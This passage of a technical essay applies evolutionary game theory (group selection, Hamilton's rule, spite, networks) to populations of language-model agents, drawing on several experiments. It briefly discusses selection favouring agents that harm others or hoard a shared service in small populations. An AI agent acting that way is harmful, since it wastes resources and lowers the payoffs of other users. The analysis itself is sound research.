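Evolving under a group score is a much easier test for cooperation than evolving under individual scores. In random groups with additive payoffs, copying by the group average favours cooperators whenever b > c, while copying by individual scores favours them only when b/n > c. With b = 3, c = 1 and groups of ten, b/n is 0.3, so cooperation meets only the first condition. An experimenter who set those payoffs knew before the run that cooperation was good for the group. The run can show whether mutation produces cooperative prompts and whether selection is efficient enough to find them, but it cannot show that such prompts would withstand a defector in their own group.

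To test whether cooperation lasts, the experimenter can evolve the population under a group score and then switch to individual scores. Some defectors must be present at the switch, because a population without any would look stable until a mutation produced one. In the example above, with 5% defectors at the switch and random groups of ten, cooperators fall from 95% to about 88% after ten generations and drop below half only after about 28. With a short follow-up, the experimenter could easily mistake this slow initial decline for lasting cooperation.

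Among these experiments, Waibel and colleagues' robot experiment comes closest to such a test. The researchers changed who received the points, and cooperation did not last. The one difference is that they did not change the level of selection, which acted on individuals throughout.

Mixed groups can also reveal weaknesses that don't appear in groups of copies. In Huynh and colleagues' game, a single player that stopped contributing in the last round often caused its group to miss the target when the other players contributed exactly their equal shares. Groups that had contributed more than necessary could still reach it. When a group reaches the target, a player that contributed 4 units less than another finishes with 4 units more. If agents are copied according to their individual payoffs within the group, the lower contributor has the advantage even when its group succeeds.

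Group scoring is still realistic in some settings. If a company buys a whole team of agents and keeps or replaces the team according to its total output, the group score is the right one to use. When many assistants have different owners, each owner judges an assistant by what it does for that owner. Willis and colleagues' simulations of user choice accordingly have agents copy other individuals rather than whole groups. An experiment should score whatever the people deciding which agents to copy are likely to look at.

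### Designs that keep both levels active

Selection acts both between and within groups when groups differ, members of a group also differ, and an agent's own success affects how often it is copied. The later test of Hamilton's rule met these conditions in its partly related teams. Waibel and colleagues' 2009 experiment did not include such teams. Partly related teams may be a useful compromise for engineers, because they preserve more genetic variety than clone teams while still allowing altruism to evolve.

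Another approach is to let copying depend on both scores. Suppose that an agent's number of copies is a weighted average, with weight g on its group's average and 1 − g on its own score. Selection between groups then stays at full strength, while selection within groups shrinks in proportion to 1 − g. With R again standing for relatedness to the whole group, cooperators gain when

(b − c)R > (1 − g)c(1 − R).

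For random groups of ten, R is 0.1. With b = 3 and c = 1, one generation starting from 50% cooperators gives:

| Weight g on the group's average | Change in cooperators' share |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2.9 percentage points |
| 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 0.78 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.8 |

Cooperation therefore spreads only if the group's result makes up more than about 78% of the copying score. An experimenter can find the point where defection stops spreading by raising g in steps, which is more informative than comparing only the two extremes. If the groups have R above one-third, cooperators gain even at g = 0, when the group's result doesn't count toward the score.

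*When groups attract* (2026) studies imitation rules of this kind, based on individual payoff, group payoff or both. In a tournament among the three rules, with results averaged over six language models, the combined rule had the highest rating and a slightly higher win rate than the others. When the researchers gave the models identities in a public goods game, models with an individual-oriented identity were the least likely to contribute. The models made these choices when asked, so the results are evidence about their preferences and do not show which rule would spread under selection.

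Traulsen and Nowak's model of splitting groups separates individual selection from group selection more clearly, because the experimenter does not have to choose a weight. A version for language-model agents could copy prompts within each group according to individual score and occasionally copy a whole group with its mixture of prompts intact. The experimenter could then vary how often groups split and how often prompts move between them, and compare the results with the threshold b/c > 1 + n/m + μ/q. That formula assumes weak selection and rare splitting, so a run that keeps only the top half of agents in each generation should not be expected to match it.

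## Group size and the range of competition

Group size, n, is the number of agents that share each game. The size of the range of competition is the number of agents the program compares with one another to select which to copy. Experiments often change both together. If an experimenter splits 60 agents into ten groups of six and lets each group play and reproduce on its own, every agent has fewer partners and fewer rivals, and either could explain a change in cooperation.

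Two experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other until one separates these numbers:

| | Agents sharing a game | Agents competing to be copied | Where cooperation did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | 4 or 64 | 512 | In the larger games |
| Huynh and colleagues | 6 | 6 or 30 | In the smaller population, at moderate and high risk |

### Games with 4 players and games with 64

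In simulations by Willis and colleagues, 512 users copy one another's model and instruction (Collective or Selfish) for 2,000 generations. Users can compare themselves with anyone in the population, so the range of competition stays the same whether 4 or 64 of them share a game.

The experiments used three games of 20 rounds each. In the public goods game, M = 2 and a contribution costs 1. In the collective-risk game, each player keeps one unit or gives it up, and everyone receives two units if at least half the group gives. In the common-pool game, players draw on a stock that regrows, and a defector takes twice as much as a cooperator. If all players defect when the stock is full, they empty it and it cannot regrow.

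The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is scaled from 0%, the lowest total the players could earn, to 100%, the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

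In the collective-risk game, the evolved populations' welfare of 23% was no better than that of a group of 64 in which nobody contributes, which is about 24%. The lowest total occurs instead when a group falls one contributor short, because the others have then given up their units for nothing.

Part of this decline came from how the strategies play in large groups, rather than from selection. The researchers also let each model's strategies play one another in fixed proportions, with no copying of successful users. In the common-pool game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mixture, but in groups of 64 even an all-Collective group reached only about half the possible welfare.

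The public goods game also changes with group size. Because the multiplier M stays at 2, a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four and about 3% in a group of 64. Keeping the return at one-half in the larger group would require M = 32, and full cooperation would then give each player 16 times as much. An experimenter can hold either the private return or the total gain constant as groups grow, but not both, and should report which.

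### Did group selection rescue cooperation in the small groups?

Willis and colleagues suggest that small group size probably helped the Collective instruction spread in the public goods and common-pool games. Small random groups are more likely to consist entirely of Collective users. If those groups do much better than the rest, the Collective instruction can spread even though Collective users do worse than Selfish users in most mixed groups.

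The payoffs of the public goods game count against this explanation if Collective users simply contribute and Selfish users don't. As previous sections showed, random groups cannot favour a costly contribution when payoffs are additive. A user who always contributes loses 0.5 per round in any group of four, or 0.25 on the rescaled payoffs. With the researchers' imitation rule and mutation rate, users who always contribute would settle at about 2% of a population whose other members always defect, whereas the observed share of Collective users was 40%.

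A robustness check supports the same conclusion. The researchers raised the number of games each user plays per generation from 4 to 16, which averages out lucky and unlucky groupings. If Collective users had depended on a few lucky groups, their share should have fallen. It stayed at 40% in the public goods game and went from 56% to 54% in the common-pool game. A strategy's success therefore depends on its average performance over random groups, and that average is too low for an unconditional contributor.

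There is also some doubt about how much of a rescue there was. Without selection, mutation between two instructions would keep each at 50% on average, so a Collective share of 40% means that selection was working mildly against the instruction. Stronger selection made this clearer:

| Intensity of selection β | Collective share, public goods | Welfare, public goods | Collective share, common pool | Welfare, common pool |
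|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53% | 71% | 61% | 83% |
| 1 | 40% | 65% | 56% | 91% |
| 4 | 18% | 49% | 12% | 94% |

In the common-pool game with groups of four, welfare rose while the Collective share collapsed, because Gemini's Selfish strategies took over 87% of the population and these strategies manage the stock well in small groups. Much of the cooperation that remained therefore came from users with the Selfish instruction, so the share of Collective users is a poor measure of cooperation.

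The most likely explanation is that many of the strategies contribute only if enough others have. This is an inference from the payoffs and the strategies' code, and the researchers did not test it. In the public goods game, Gemini's Collective strategies were closest to a rule of contributing only when all three other players had contributed in the previous round.

Group size matters a great deal to such a rule. Suppose a share x of users contribute in the first round and afterwards only if everyone else has just contributed, while all other users always defect. The rule costs 1 − M/n in the first round. If all n − 1 partners follow it too, each of the remaining 19 rounds pays 2 instead of 1. Its average lead over defection is therefore

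19x^(n−1) − (1 − M/n).

With M = 2, this is positive in groups of four once x exceeds 30%. In groups of 64, x must exceed 95%, because a single defector among 63 partners ends cooperation. A population that starts evenly split between the two types would move towards the conditional rule in the small groups and away from it in the large ones.

One can still call this group selection, since groups of conditional contributors earn more and their success would appear in the Price equation as selection between groups. But cooperation succeeds here because the game is repeated. If agents met only once and payoffs were additive, small random groups would not protect cooperation.

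One further run could settle whether conditional play is responsible for the Collective share in groups of four. The experimenter would replace every strategy with one that contributes with a fixed probability, equal to the average contribution rate for its model and instruction, whatever the others do. Group size, random grouping and imitation would stay the same. If the share remained near 40%, random grouping would be enough. If conditional play is responsible, the share should fall to a few percent.

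### One table of six, or thirty agents at random tables

Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six players and varied the size of the population in which agents compete. In their game, described earlier, the six players must together put 120 units into a pool or lose everything with probability p. The researchers mixed pairs of models in groups in every proportion, measured what each model earned, and used those payoffs to calculate which of five models would prevail if agents copied higher earners. A population of six plays as a single group, while agents in a population of 30 play in random groups of six and compare their earnings with those of anyone in the population.

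| Risk p | Favoured among 6 agents | Groups reaching the target | Favoured among 30 agents | Groups reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Qwen3-235B | 9% | Qwen3-235B | 0% |
| 0.5 | Qwen3-235B | 28% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% |
| 0.9 | Qwen3-235B | 47% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% |

The success rates are for single-model groups, weighted by how often each model would make up the whole population. Picking a model at random would give a success rate of about 75% at every risk level. Failure does severe harm at p = 0.9 but little at p = 0.1, because at the lower risk players who contribute nothing do better on average than players who reach the target.

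Gemini contributes its equal share of 20 units in almost every game. Qwen contributes the least relative to the other players in its group, mostly because it tends to skip the last round. The data show no sign that it does this to gain an advantage, since it skipped about 93% of the time both when the group needed its contribution to reach the target and when it did not.

The payoffs at p = 0.9 show why the number of rivals matters so much. In a group of six Gemini agents, each earns 20. If Qwen replaces one of them, the group often misses its target, and Qwen earns 9.52 on average while the five Gemini agents earn 9.16. Qwen has cut its own earnings by more than half, but it is now the highest earner in the group, and a population of six has no agents outside the group to copy.

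In a population of 30, the other 24 Gemini agents sit at tables without Qwen and still earn 20 each. The average Gemini agent therefore earns 18.1, nearly twice as much as Qwen. A single Qwen agent has a 26% chance of taking over a population of six, compared with 17% if payoffs made no difference, but almost no chance of taking over a population of 30. One or two agents outside Qwen's table are enough to change the outcome, since Gemini becomes the favoured model once the population reaches seven when p = 0.9 and eight when p = 0.5.

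Huynh and colleagues point out most of this result's limits. Changing the size of the population also changes which mixtures of models occur at the tables and how a newcomer spreads, so they did not vary the range of competition alone. The outcome also depends on which models compete. Without Qwen, GPT-5.6 Luna wins the one-table population, and the expected success rate at p = 0.5 rises from 28% to 85%. When selection is ten times weaker, no model dominates the one-table population. Rewording the prompt greatly changed how often Qwen skipped the last round, so a different prompt might produce a different winner.

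A cleaner test would keep 30 agents at random tables throughout and change only whom they may copy. Agents could copy only their tablemates in one arm and anyone in the other. The Qwen agent would have the same 9.52 points in both arms, but it would be ahead in the first and far behind in the second.

### Why harming others can pay in a small population

Qwen's success at a single table is an example of a general result Hamilton published in 1970. In a population of N agents, an agent's relatedness to each of the others is −1/(N − 1) when relatedness is measured against the whole population, including the agent itself. That is −0.2 for N = 6 and about −0.03 for N = 30. This negative relatedness gave defectors their extra lead in small populations.

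Hamilton's rule also covers harm, which is a negative benefit. Multiplied by a negative relatedness, it counts in the actor's favour. If an act costs the actor C and costs all the others together H, selection favours it when

H/(N − 1) > C.

The total harm must be more than five times the cost among six agents, and more than 29 times the cost among 30.

For the p = 0.9 payoffs, the rule gives the same answer as the comparison of earnings. When Qwen joins five Gemini agents, it earns 10.48 less than a Gemini agent would have earned in its place, and it reduces each Gemini agent's earnings by 10.84, or 54.2 in total. That total is 5.2 times Qwen's own loss, which is enough to satisfy the rule among six agents but not among seven.

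In the games of Wang and colleagues, a player could give up one point to take 50 away from another. With these payoffs, selection favours fining others at random whenever the range of competition contains 50 agents or fewer, and their population had exactly 50. Selection can therefore favour a penalty in surprisingly large populations if the punisher loses far fewer points than the target. The agents also learned during their lives, so selection alone cannot predict how often they fined each other.

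Biologists disagree about whether to call such behaviour spite, meaning an act that lowers the reproductive success of both the actor and the victim. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that indiscriminate harm is selfish because the actor gains more offspring from weaker competition than it loses by carrying out the harm. They measure the actor's relatedness to its victims relative to the bystanders who benefit from the harm, and they don't count the actor as a bystander. If the actor chooses victims at random, this relatedness is zero, so only the actor's own gain can explain the act. On their account, true spite requires the actor to pick out victims that are less related to it than the bystanders are.

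Both ways of counting predict the same direction of selection. The distinction matters because it shows that selfish harm requires only that an agent carry a trait that harms others enough, in a population where few others compete with it. The agent does not need to recognise anyone, hold a grudge or reason about rivals.

Patel and colleagues model animals that defend a larger territory than they can use, which keeps others from breeding. If each unit of territory reduces the owner's offspring by *a*, selection favours a size of 1/(*aN*), where *N* is the number of competitors. With *a* = 0.05, that is two units among ten competitors and 0.2 among a hundred. The model suggests that if an AI agent reserved more of a shared service than its user needs, selection would act much less strongly against this waste when the agent had only a few rivals. Patel and colleagues cite fig wasps as a possible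 natural example of such extreme selfishness, since the males fight over females more fiercely when there are fewer males in a fig.

The N in these formulas is the number of agents that compete with one another, which may be far smaller than the population. *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004) reports that earlier models in which spite evolved had often assumed local competition without stating it. If a platform has 30,000 agents but the program ranks each agent only against the five others at its table, N is 6, and the size of the platform does not protect against spite.

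### Keeping relatives together can gain nothing

One of the simplest ways to favour cooperation is to keep each new copy in its parent's pool of agents, which raises relatedness. But whether this helps cooperators depends on where the copies compete for places, and local competition undermines it.

In the earlier example of two groups of ten, cooperators rose from 50% to 50.3% of the population because group A, with more cooperators, left 66 copies and group B only 54. Suppose the program instead fills exactly ten slots for each group from that group's own copies. Group A's extra copies can then displace only other copies from group A, so they don't increase its share of the population. The cooperators' share still falls to 77.6% in group A and 17.0% in group B, but both groups now count equally, so the overall share drops to 47.3%, even though the game and the grouping are the same.

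Biologists call a population viscous when its members stay close to where they were born. According to *Altruism in viscous populations* (Taylor, 1992), neighbours who interact in such a population tend to be relatives, which promotes altruism, but neighbours who compete for resources also tend to be relatives, which opposes it. In Taylor's model the two effects cancel exactly, so the favoured level of altruism doesn't depend on how many individuals disperse (*Kin selection of time travel*).

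One can follow the cancellation in a population of many groups of ten, with b = 3 and c = 1. All agents are replaced every generation, every group always has ten places, and each copy moves to a random other group with probability μ. As before, R is relatedness to the whole group, counting the actor. A cooperative act adds b − c copies to the group's output. A fraction 1 − μ of them stay, and a fraction 1 − μ of the copies they compete with at home are also locals, with relatedness R to the actor. Cooperators therefore gain only if

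Rb − c − (1 − μ)²R(b − c) > 0.

The first two terms are Hamilton's rule for competition across the whole population. The last is the loss from displacing relatives.

| Copies that leave | R | Rb − c | Loss from displacing relatives | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0 | −0.70 |
| 50% | 0.13 | −0.61 | 0.06 | −0.68 |
| 10% | 0.37 | +0.11 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| 2% | 0.74 | +1.21 | 1.42 | −0.20 |

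Keeping more copies at home raises R from 0.10 to 0.74 and weakens selection against cooperators, but cooperation never spreads, even in the last two rows, where Rb − c alone would predict that it does. This is because the net effect always has the same sign as b/n − c. As in random groups, cooperation spreads only if a contributor gets back more than it gave.

The useful quantity is relatedness relative to an agent's competitors. According to *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994), Hamilton's rule still gives the right answer if relatedness is measured against local competitors. *Sperm Sociality* illustrates why. If two versions of a gene are equally common, two strangers have the same version half the time and two sisters three-quarters of the time, so a sister is a better-than-average recipient of help in the population at large. If all her competitors are also sisters, three-quarters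 is the average, and helping her does not make that version more common.

Suppose that an agent's partners have relatedness r to it, and that a share L of its competitors come from the same related group while the rest come from the whole population. Measured against its competitors, the partners' relatedness is

(r − Lr)/(1 − Lr).

With r = 0.5, this falls as competition becomes more local:

| Share L of competition that is local | Relatedness measured against competitors |
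|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 |

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators need a value above 1/3, so they spread only if less than half of the competition is local. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* states the general requirement that competition be less local than cooperation. Waibel and colleagues' robots met this requirement because they shared food within groups of eight but competed across the whole population of 1,600. A single table of six is the opposite extreme, because every beneficiary is also a rival.

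Taylor's cancellation depends on details that an experimenter can change. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* lists several models in which staying near relatives does promote altruism, for example because groups can grow, expand into empty sites, or send out relatives together. An experimenter could easily set up equivalents for software agents by moving slots from less productive pools to a productive one, giving spare computing capacity to new pools founded by successful ones, or moving copies from the same pool in batches. *Altruism in viscous populations revisited* (Whitlock and Van Dyken, 2011) argues that the cancellation is not exact even within the kind of model Taylor used. The cancellation is still a good first approximation when pools have fixed sizes, and it shows that high relatedness alone may not be enough to favor altruism.

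### Group size can change behaviour without selection

So far, group size has mattered because it affects which agents are copied, but it can also change how a population of language models behaves when no agents are copied. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a naming game. At each step, two random agents each choose one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the game continues until the whole population uses one word or time runs out. All agents in a population run on the same model, and none are copied or removed.

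To reach large populations, the researchers first recorded how likely each model was to choose either word after every possible history, and then simulated agents with those probabilities. GPT-4o had no initial preference between the words "White" and "African", but its populations came to favour "African", and did so more reliably the larger they were:

| Number of agents | Share of populations that settled on "African" |
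|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Chance explains the difference. In a small population, whichever word gets an early lead by chance enters most agents' memories and wins. In a large one, early accidents average out, and how the model responds to its memories decides the outcome. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

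The naming game is a coordination problem in which agents gain nothing by exploiting a partner, so these results don't show how size affects cooperation in a social dilemma. Flint and colleagues conclude only that researchers can no longer assume, without testing, that such effects are negligible for cooperation, collusion or deception. An experiment on selection can test for them with runs without copying at every group size and population size it uses. If cooperation falls as much with larger groups in these runs as in the runs with copying, the agents are responding to group size and selection has not caused the decline.

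## Networks: when agents meet and copy only their neighbours

On a network, each agent plays only with its neighbours, and copies spread only from neighbour to neighbour. Members of a lineage therefore end up side by side, and cooperators have more cooperating neighbours than defectors do. But relatives also compete with one another for places, and in Taylor's model this competition cancelled the advantage of living together. On a network, it may cancel all or only part of the advantage, depending on how a copy gets its place.

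### Clusters on a grid

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May placed cooperators and defectors on a grid. Each player played with those around it, then copied the strategy of the highest scorer nearby. For some payoffs, both types survived indefinitely in constantly changing patterns, although the players had no memory and could not recognise one another.

*Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) follows their design with 10,000 players on a 100 by 100 grid, each with eight neighbours. When two cooperators meet, each earns 1 point. A defector earns T points from a cooperator, where T is between 1 and 2, and all other payoffs are zero. After every round, each player copies its best-scoring neighbour's strategy if that neighbour scored higher.

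Suppose that T = 1.65 and that large blocks of cooperators and defectors meet, in some places along a straight border and in others at a corner:

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator well inside its block | 8 | 8 |
| Cooperator on a straight border | 5 | 5 |
| Defector on a straight border | 3 | 4.95 |
| Defector on a corner that juts into the cooperators | 5 | 8.25 |

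A defector on the straight border sees a cooperator with 5 points, slightly more than its own 4.95, and becomes a cooperator. The cooperators on the border see an even higher score behind them and keep cooperating, so their block advances. At the corner, the defector's 8.25 points beat the score of every cooperator nearby, and the cooperators next to it start to defect. EvoLudo, a website of interactive simulations, also describes clusters of cooperators that expand along straight borders but are vulnerable at corners and ragged edges. With these payoffs, clusters can survive roughly as long as T is below 5/3, the value at which a defector on a straight border scores the same as the cooperators it faces. According to EvoLudo, noise in the copying or in the grid tends to narrow this range further.

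The straight border would not move in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. A border defector scores 9, a border cooperator 7 and a cooperator further back 16, so every player's best-scoring neighbour is of its own type. Cooperators would advance only if b were more than 4c.

### The rule b/c > k

Copying the best neighbour without fail is an extreme form of selection. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied the opposite extreme, where payoffs only slightly affect who reproduces. Every agent plays the donation game with each of its k neighbours and adds up the payoffs. At each step a random agent dies, and its neighbours compete for the vacancy with chances proportional to their fitness. Selection then favours cooperation if

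b/c > k.

If this condition holds, a single cooperator's descendants take over the population more often than they would by chance, and a single defector's descendants do so less often. The rule assumes weak selection and a population much larger than k.

When a cooperator and a defector compete for the same vacancy, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour, because offspring settle next to their parents. That neighbour gives it an extra b, but it loses c for each of its k neighbours. The cooperator is therefore ahead if b exceeds kc.

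One extra cooperator among the k − 1 neighbours other than the vacancy corresponds to a relatedness of 1/(k − 1), or 1/3 when k = 4. If agents competed with the whole population, Hamilton's rule would put the threshold at 3. The actual threshold is 4 because an agent's rivals for a vacancy also tend to be its relatives, and this local competition cancels only part of the advantage.

Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the rule with an approximation that ignores loops in the network, such as when two of an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) later proved it for all sufficiently large networks in which every agent has k neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues also checked the rule by simulation, using a million runs for each estimate because weak selection changes the chance of a takeover only slightly.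 Experiments with language models usually have only a few runs and much stronger selection, so they cannot test the exact threshold in this way.

### How a copy gets its place

A ring, where each agent has two neighbours, shows why the copying rule matters so much. Suppose that a block of cooperators borders a block of defectors, with b = 3 and c = 1:

| Position | Score |
|---|---|
| Cooperator one place behind the border | 4 |
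| Cooperator on the border | 1 |
| Defector on the border | 3 |
| Defector one place behind the border | 0 |

If the border cooperator dies, a cooperator with 4 points and a defector with 3 compete for its place. If the border defector dies, a cooperator with 1 point competes with a defector with 0. The cooperator leads by b − 2c = 1 in both contests, so the cooperators' block tends to grow, as the rule predicts for k = 2.

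Now suppose the program first picks a parent from the whole population, with probability proportional to fitness, and then replaces a random neighbour of that parent with its offspring. The border can move only when one of the two agents on it becomes a parent. The defector there scores 3 and the cooperator scores 1. The difference is always 2c, however large b is, so defectors advance.

Whether the program picks the vacancy or the parent first can make a large difference, even in a small population. Suppose 50 agents form a ring, half of them cooperators in one unbroken block, and each point of payoff adds 0.1 to a baseline fitness of 1. Cooperators take over in about 89% of runs when neighbours compete for vacancies, but in only about 1.5% when the program picks the parent first.

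Ohtsuki and colleagues also studied a rule under which a random agent either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to fitness. This raises the threshold to k + 2, because a defector on the edge of a cluster scores more than a cooperator there and is more likely to keep its strategy. Fermi imitation of a single random neighbour is even worse for cooperators. On the ring, a cooperator on the edge of a cluster compares itself directly with the defector next to it and always scores 2c less.

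| How a copy gets its place | Selection favours cooperation if | On a large ring with b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours compete for a random vacancy | b/c > k | Yes |
| A random agent keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour | b/c > k + 2 | No |
| The program picks a parent by fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | Never | No |
| An agent compares itself with one random neighbour (Fermi) | Never | No |

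The table assumes weak selection and equal numbers of neighbours.

*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) explains the difference by the distance between competitors. Two agents that compete for the same vacancy are two steps apart, so the neighbours that a cooperator helps are not its direct rivals. When the program picks the parent first, an agent competes with its immediate neighbours, because a neighbour that does well is likely to replace it. A cooperator then helps its closest rivals, and defectors have exactly the same advantage as in a well-mixed population of the same size.

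Cooperation can succeed whether birth or death comes first, but payoffs must affect the competition between neighbours. Allen, Lippner and Nowak found that it can succeed if the program picks a random parent first and payoffs then determine which neighbour the offspring replaces. It fails if payoffs determine who dies anywhere in the population and a random neighbour fills the place.

*Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (2016) shows that parent-first copying never favours cooperation, however cooperators and defectors are initially arranged. When neighbours compete for vacancies instead, a careful arrangement can lower the threshold for cooperation. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) finds that with parent-first copying inside each group, cooperation needs stronger competition between groups on a network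 than in well-mixed groups.

### Small networks and uneven ties

The rule b/c > k is an approximation for large networks. For a network of N agents with k neighbours each, where neighbours compete for vacancies, Allen, Lippner and Nowak's condition gives the exact threshold under weak selection:

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

If k is half of N or more, no positive benefit is large enough. For N = 50, the thresholds are:

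| Neighbours k | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.09 |
| 4 | 4.57 |
| 10 | 16 |
| 25 to 49 | Selection never favours cooperation |

The formula comes from tracing ancestries backwards. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average times until the ancestral lines of two places one, two and three random steps apart meet. A cooperator's rival is two steps away, and the rival's neighbours are three steps away. Selection favours cooperation if b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂, where the left side reflects the extra help a cooperator gets from its neighbours and the right side reflects the cost its rival may avoid. *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives the times as N − 1, N − 2 and N + N/k − 3, which lead to the same threshold. With 50 agents and k = 4, the times are 49, 48 and 59.5, so b/c must exceed 48/10.5, or about 4.57.

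On a complete network, where all 50 agents are neighbours, the formula gives a threshold of −49. A negative threshold means that selection can favour harm, in this case under Hamilton's condition for a population of 50.

Cooperation can therefore fail in small experiments even when b/c is above k. For example, with k = 4 and b/c = 5, the network needs more than 32 agents.

The number of neighbours also matters less than how an agent divides its interactions among them. Suppose every agent in a large network has 70% of its interactions with one neighbour and 10% with each of three others, and copies them in the same proportions. Each agent then has 1/(0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), or about 1.9, effective neighbours by Allen, Lippner and Nowak's measure. Cooperation would succeed at b/c = 3, but would fail if agents divided their interactions equally among the four. An experimenter can therefore help cooperators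 by making some ties much stronger than others, without removing any.

### Games and networks where the advantage disappears

In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli showed that spatial structure often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game. In this game, two players both benefit if at least one of them does a job. Suppose that the job is worth 5 to each player and costs 4, which they split if both help:

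| | Partner helps | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Helper earns | 3 | 1 |
| Non-helper earns | 5 | 0 |

Unlike in the donation game, an agent whose partner does nothing earns more by helping. In a large well-mixed population, helpers therefore spread when rare, and they earn the same as non-helpers when one-third of the agents help.

On a ring with Fermi imitation, helpers tend to disappear. A helper next to a non-helper earns at most 3 + 1 = 4 from its two games, while that non-helper earns at least 5, so every comparison between neighbours of different types favours the non-helper. In the well-mixed population, rare helpers survive because most non-helpers meet no helper and earn nothing. On the ring, helpers compare themselves only with their neighbours, who benefit from their help.

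This result also depends on the copying rule, since a network that reduces cooperation under one rule can increase it under another. If neighbours on the same ring competed for vacancies, a block of helpers would grow, because helpers would lead 6 to 5 in one border contest and 4 to 0 in the other.

Scale-free networks have a few highly connected agents, called hubs, and many with few neighbours. In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco found that cooperation does especially well on them. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* describes this as a result for strong selection, where a player's fitness is its payoff from the game. The result also depends on whether the program adds up an agent's payoffs or averages them.

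Consider a cooperating hub with 20 neighbours, half of them cooperators, when b = 3 and c = 1. One of its neighbours is a defector with no other links:

| Scoring | Cooperating hub | Defecting neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Total over all games | 10 | 3 |
| Average per game | 0.5 | 3 |
| Total, with a fee of 1 per game | −10 | 2 |

When agents compare total scores, the cooperating hub's neighbours copy it, and its total rises to 40 once they all cooperate. A defecting hub would start with 30 points, but its income would fall to zero as its neighbours copied it. Hubs therefore spread cooperation under this scoring. When agents compare average scores, the cooperating hub scores lower than its defecting neighbour. A small fee for every game also removes the hub's lead. For AI agents, scoring by total revenue might favour a busy cooperative agent that scoring by revenue per task would penalise.

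With averaged payoffs, network structure can still matter, but hubs alone are not enough to favour cooperation. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) assumed weak selection and competition for vacancies, and calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random networks, including scale-free ones. Only 71% of the networks had a positive threshold, so on the others no benefit would be large enough. Every positive threshold was above the network's average number of neighbours.

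Small changes to a network can have large effects. On a star, where all agents but the hub are linked only to the hub, selection never favours cooperation. Joining two large stars by their hubs lowers the threshold to 2.5, and joining many such hubs to one another lowers it to about 1.5, which is less than the average number of neighbours per agent (two). An experimenter should therefore calculate the threshold for the exact network and scoring method rather than rely on a label such as "scale-free".

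### People on fixed networks

For years, experiments with people found little evidence that fixed networks promoted cooperation. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) argued that most of these experiments had used payoffs and networks for which the theory predicted no benefit. One experiment, for example, had b/c = 3 and k = 4.

Rand and colleagues put participants on rings, where each could pay to help all of their neighbours or do nothing. After each round, participants saw their neighbours' choices and earnings. In the laboratory, 109 students played 50 rounds in sessions of about eight. Each had two neighbours (k = 2), and the benefit-to-cost ratio of helping (b/c) was 6. Cooperation stayed high when positions were fixed and declined when the researchers shuffled them every round.

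A larger online experiment with 1,163 participants combined values of 2, 4 and 6 for both k and b/c. Over 15 rounds, cooperation stabilised and cooperators formed clusters only where b/c was above k. Where b/c was equal to k or lower, cooperation kept falling. The result held after the researchers accounted for b/c itself, and shuffling participants' positions again made cooperation decline.

This is good evidence that the rule can predict human behaviour, but weaker evidence for the mechanism behind it. The theory assumes fixed strategies that spread when agents copy successful neighbours. The participants could see who was earning more, but they could change strategy for any reason. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* found no positive contagion of cooperation between neighbours in a separate experiment on fixed networks. Rand and colleagues point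 out that repeated play with the same partners cannot be the whole explanation, since cooperation declined in many earlier experiments where partners also stayed the same.

Two earlier experiments met the condition but did not produce stable cooperation. In one, the researchers ran each of two large networks only once, which makes the result hard to interpret. That experiment has since become a benchmark for language models.

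### Language-model agents on networks

In most network experiments with language models, the agents choose their own moves without copying others. Han, Battu and colleagues (2024), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, repeated the ring experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, telling the models to act like human participants. They used 8 or 25 agents and ran each condition five times. In the 25-agent rings, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time, regardless of the number of neighbours (k) or the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c). GPT-4 cooperated more when each agent had few neighbours and the benefit was high, but with 8 agents it cooperated more in a well-mixed population than on the ring.

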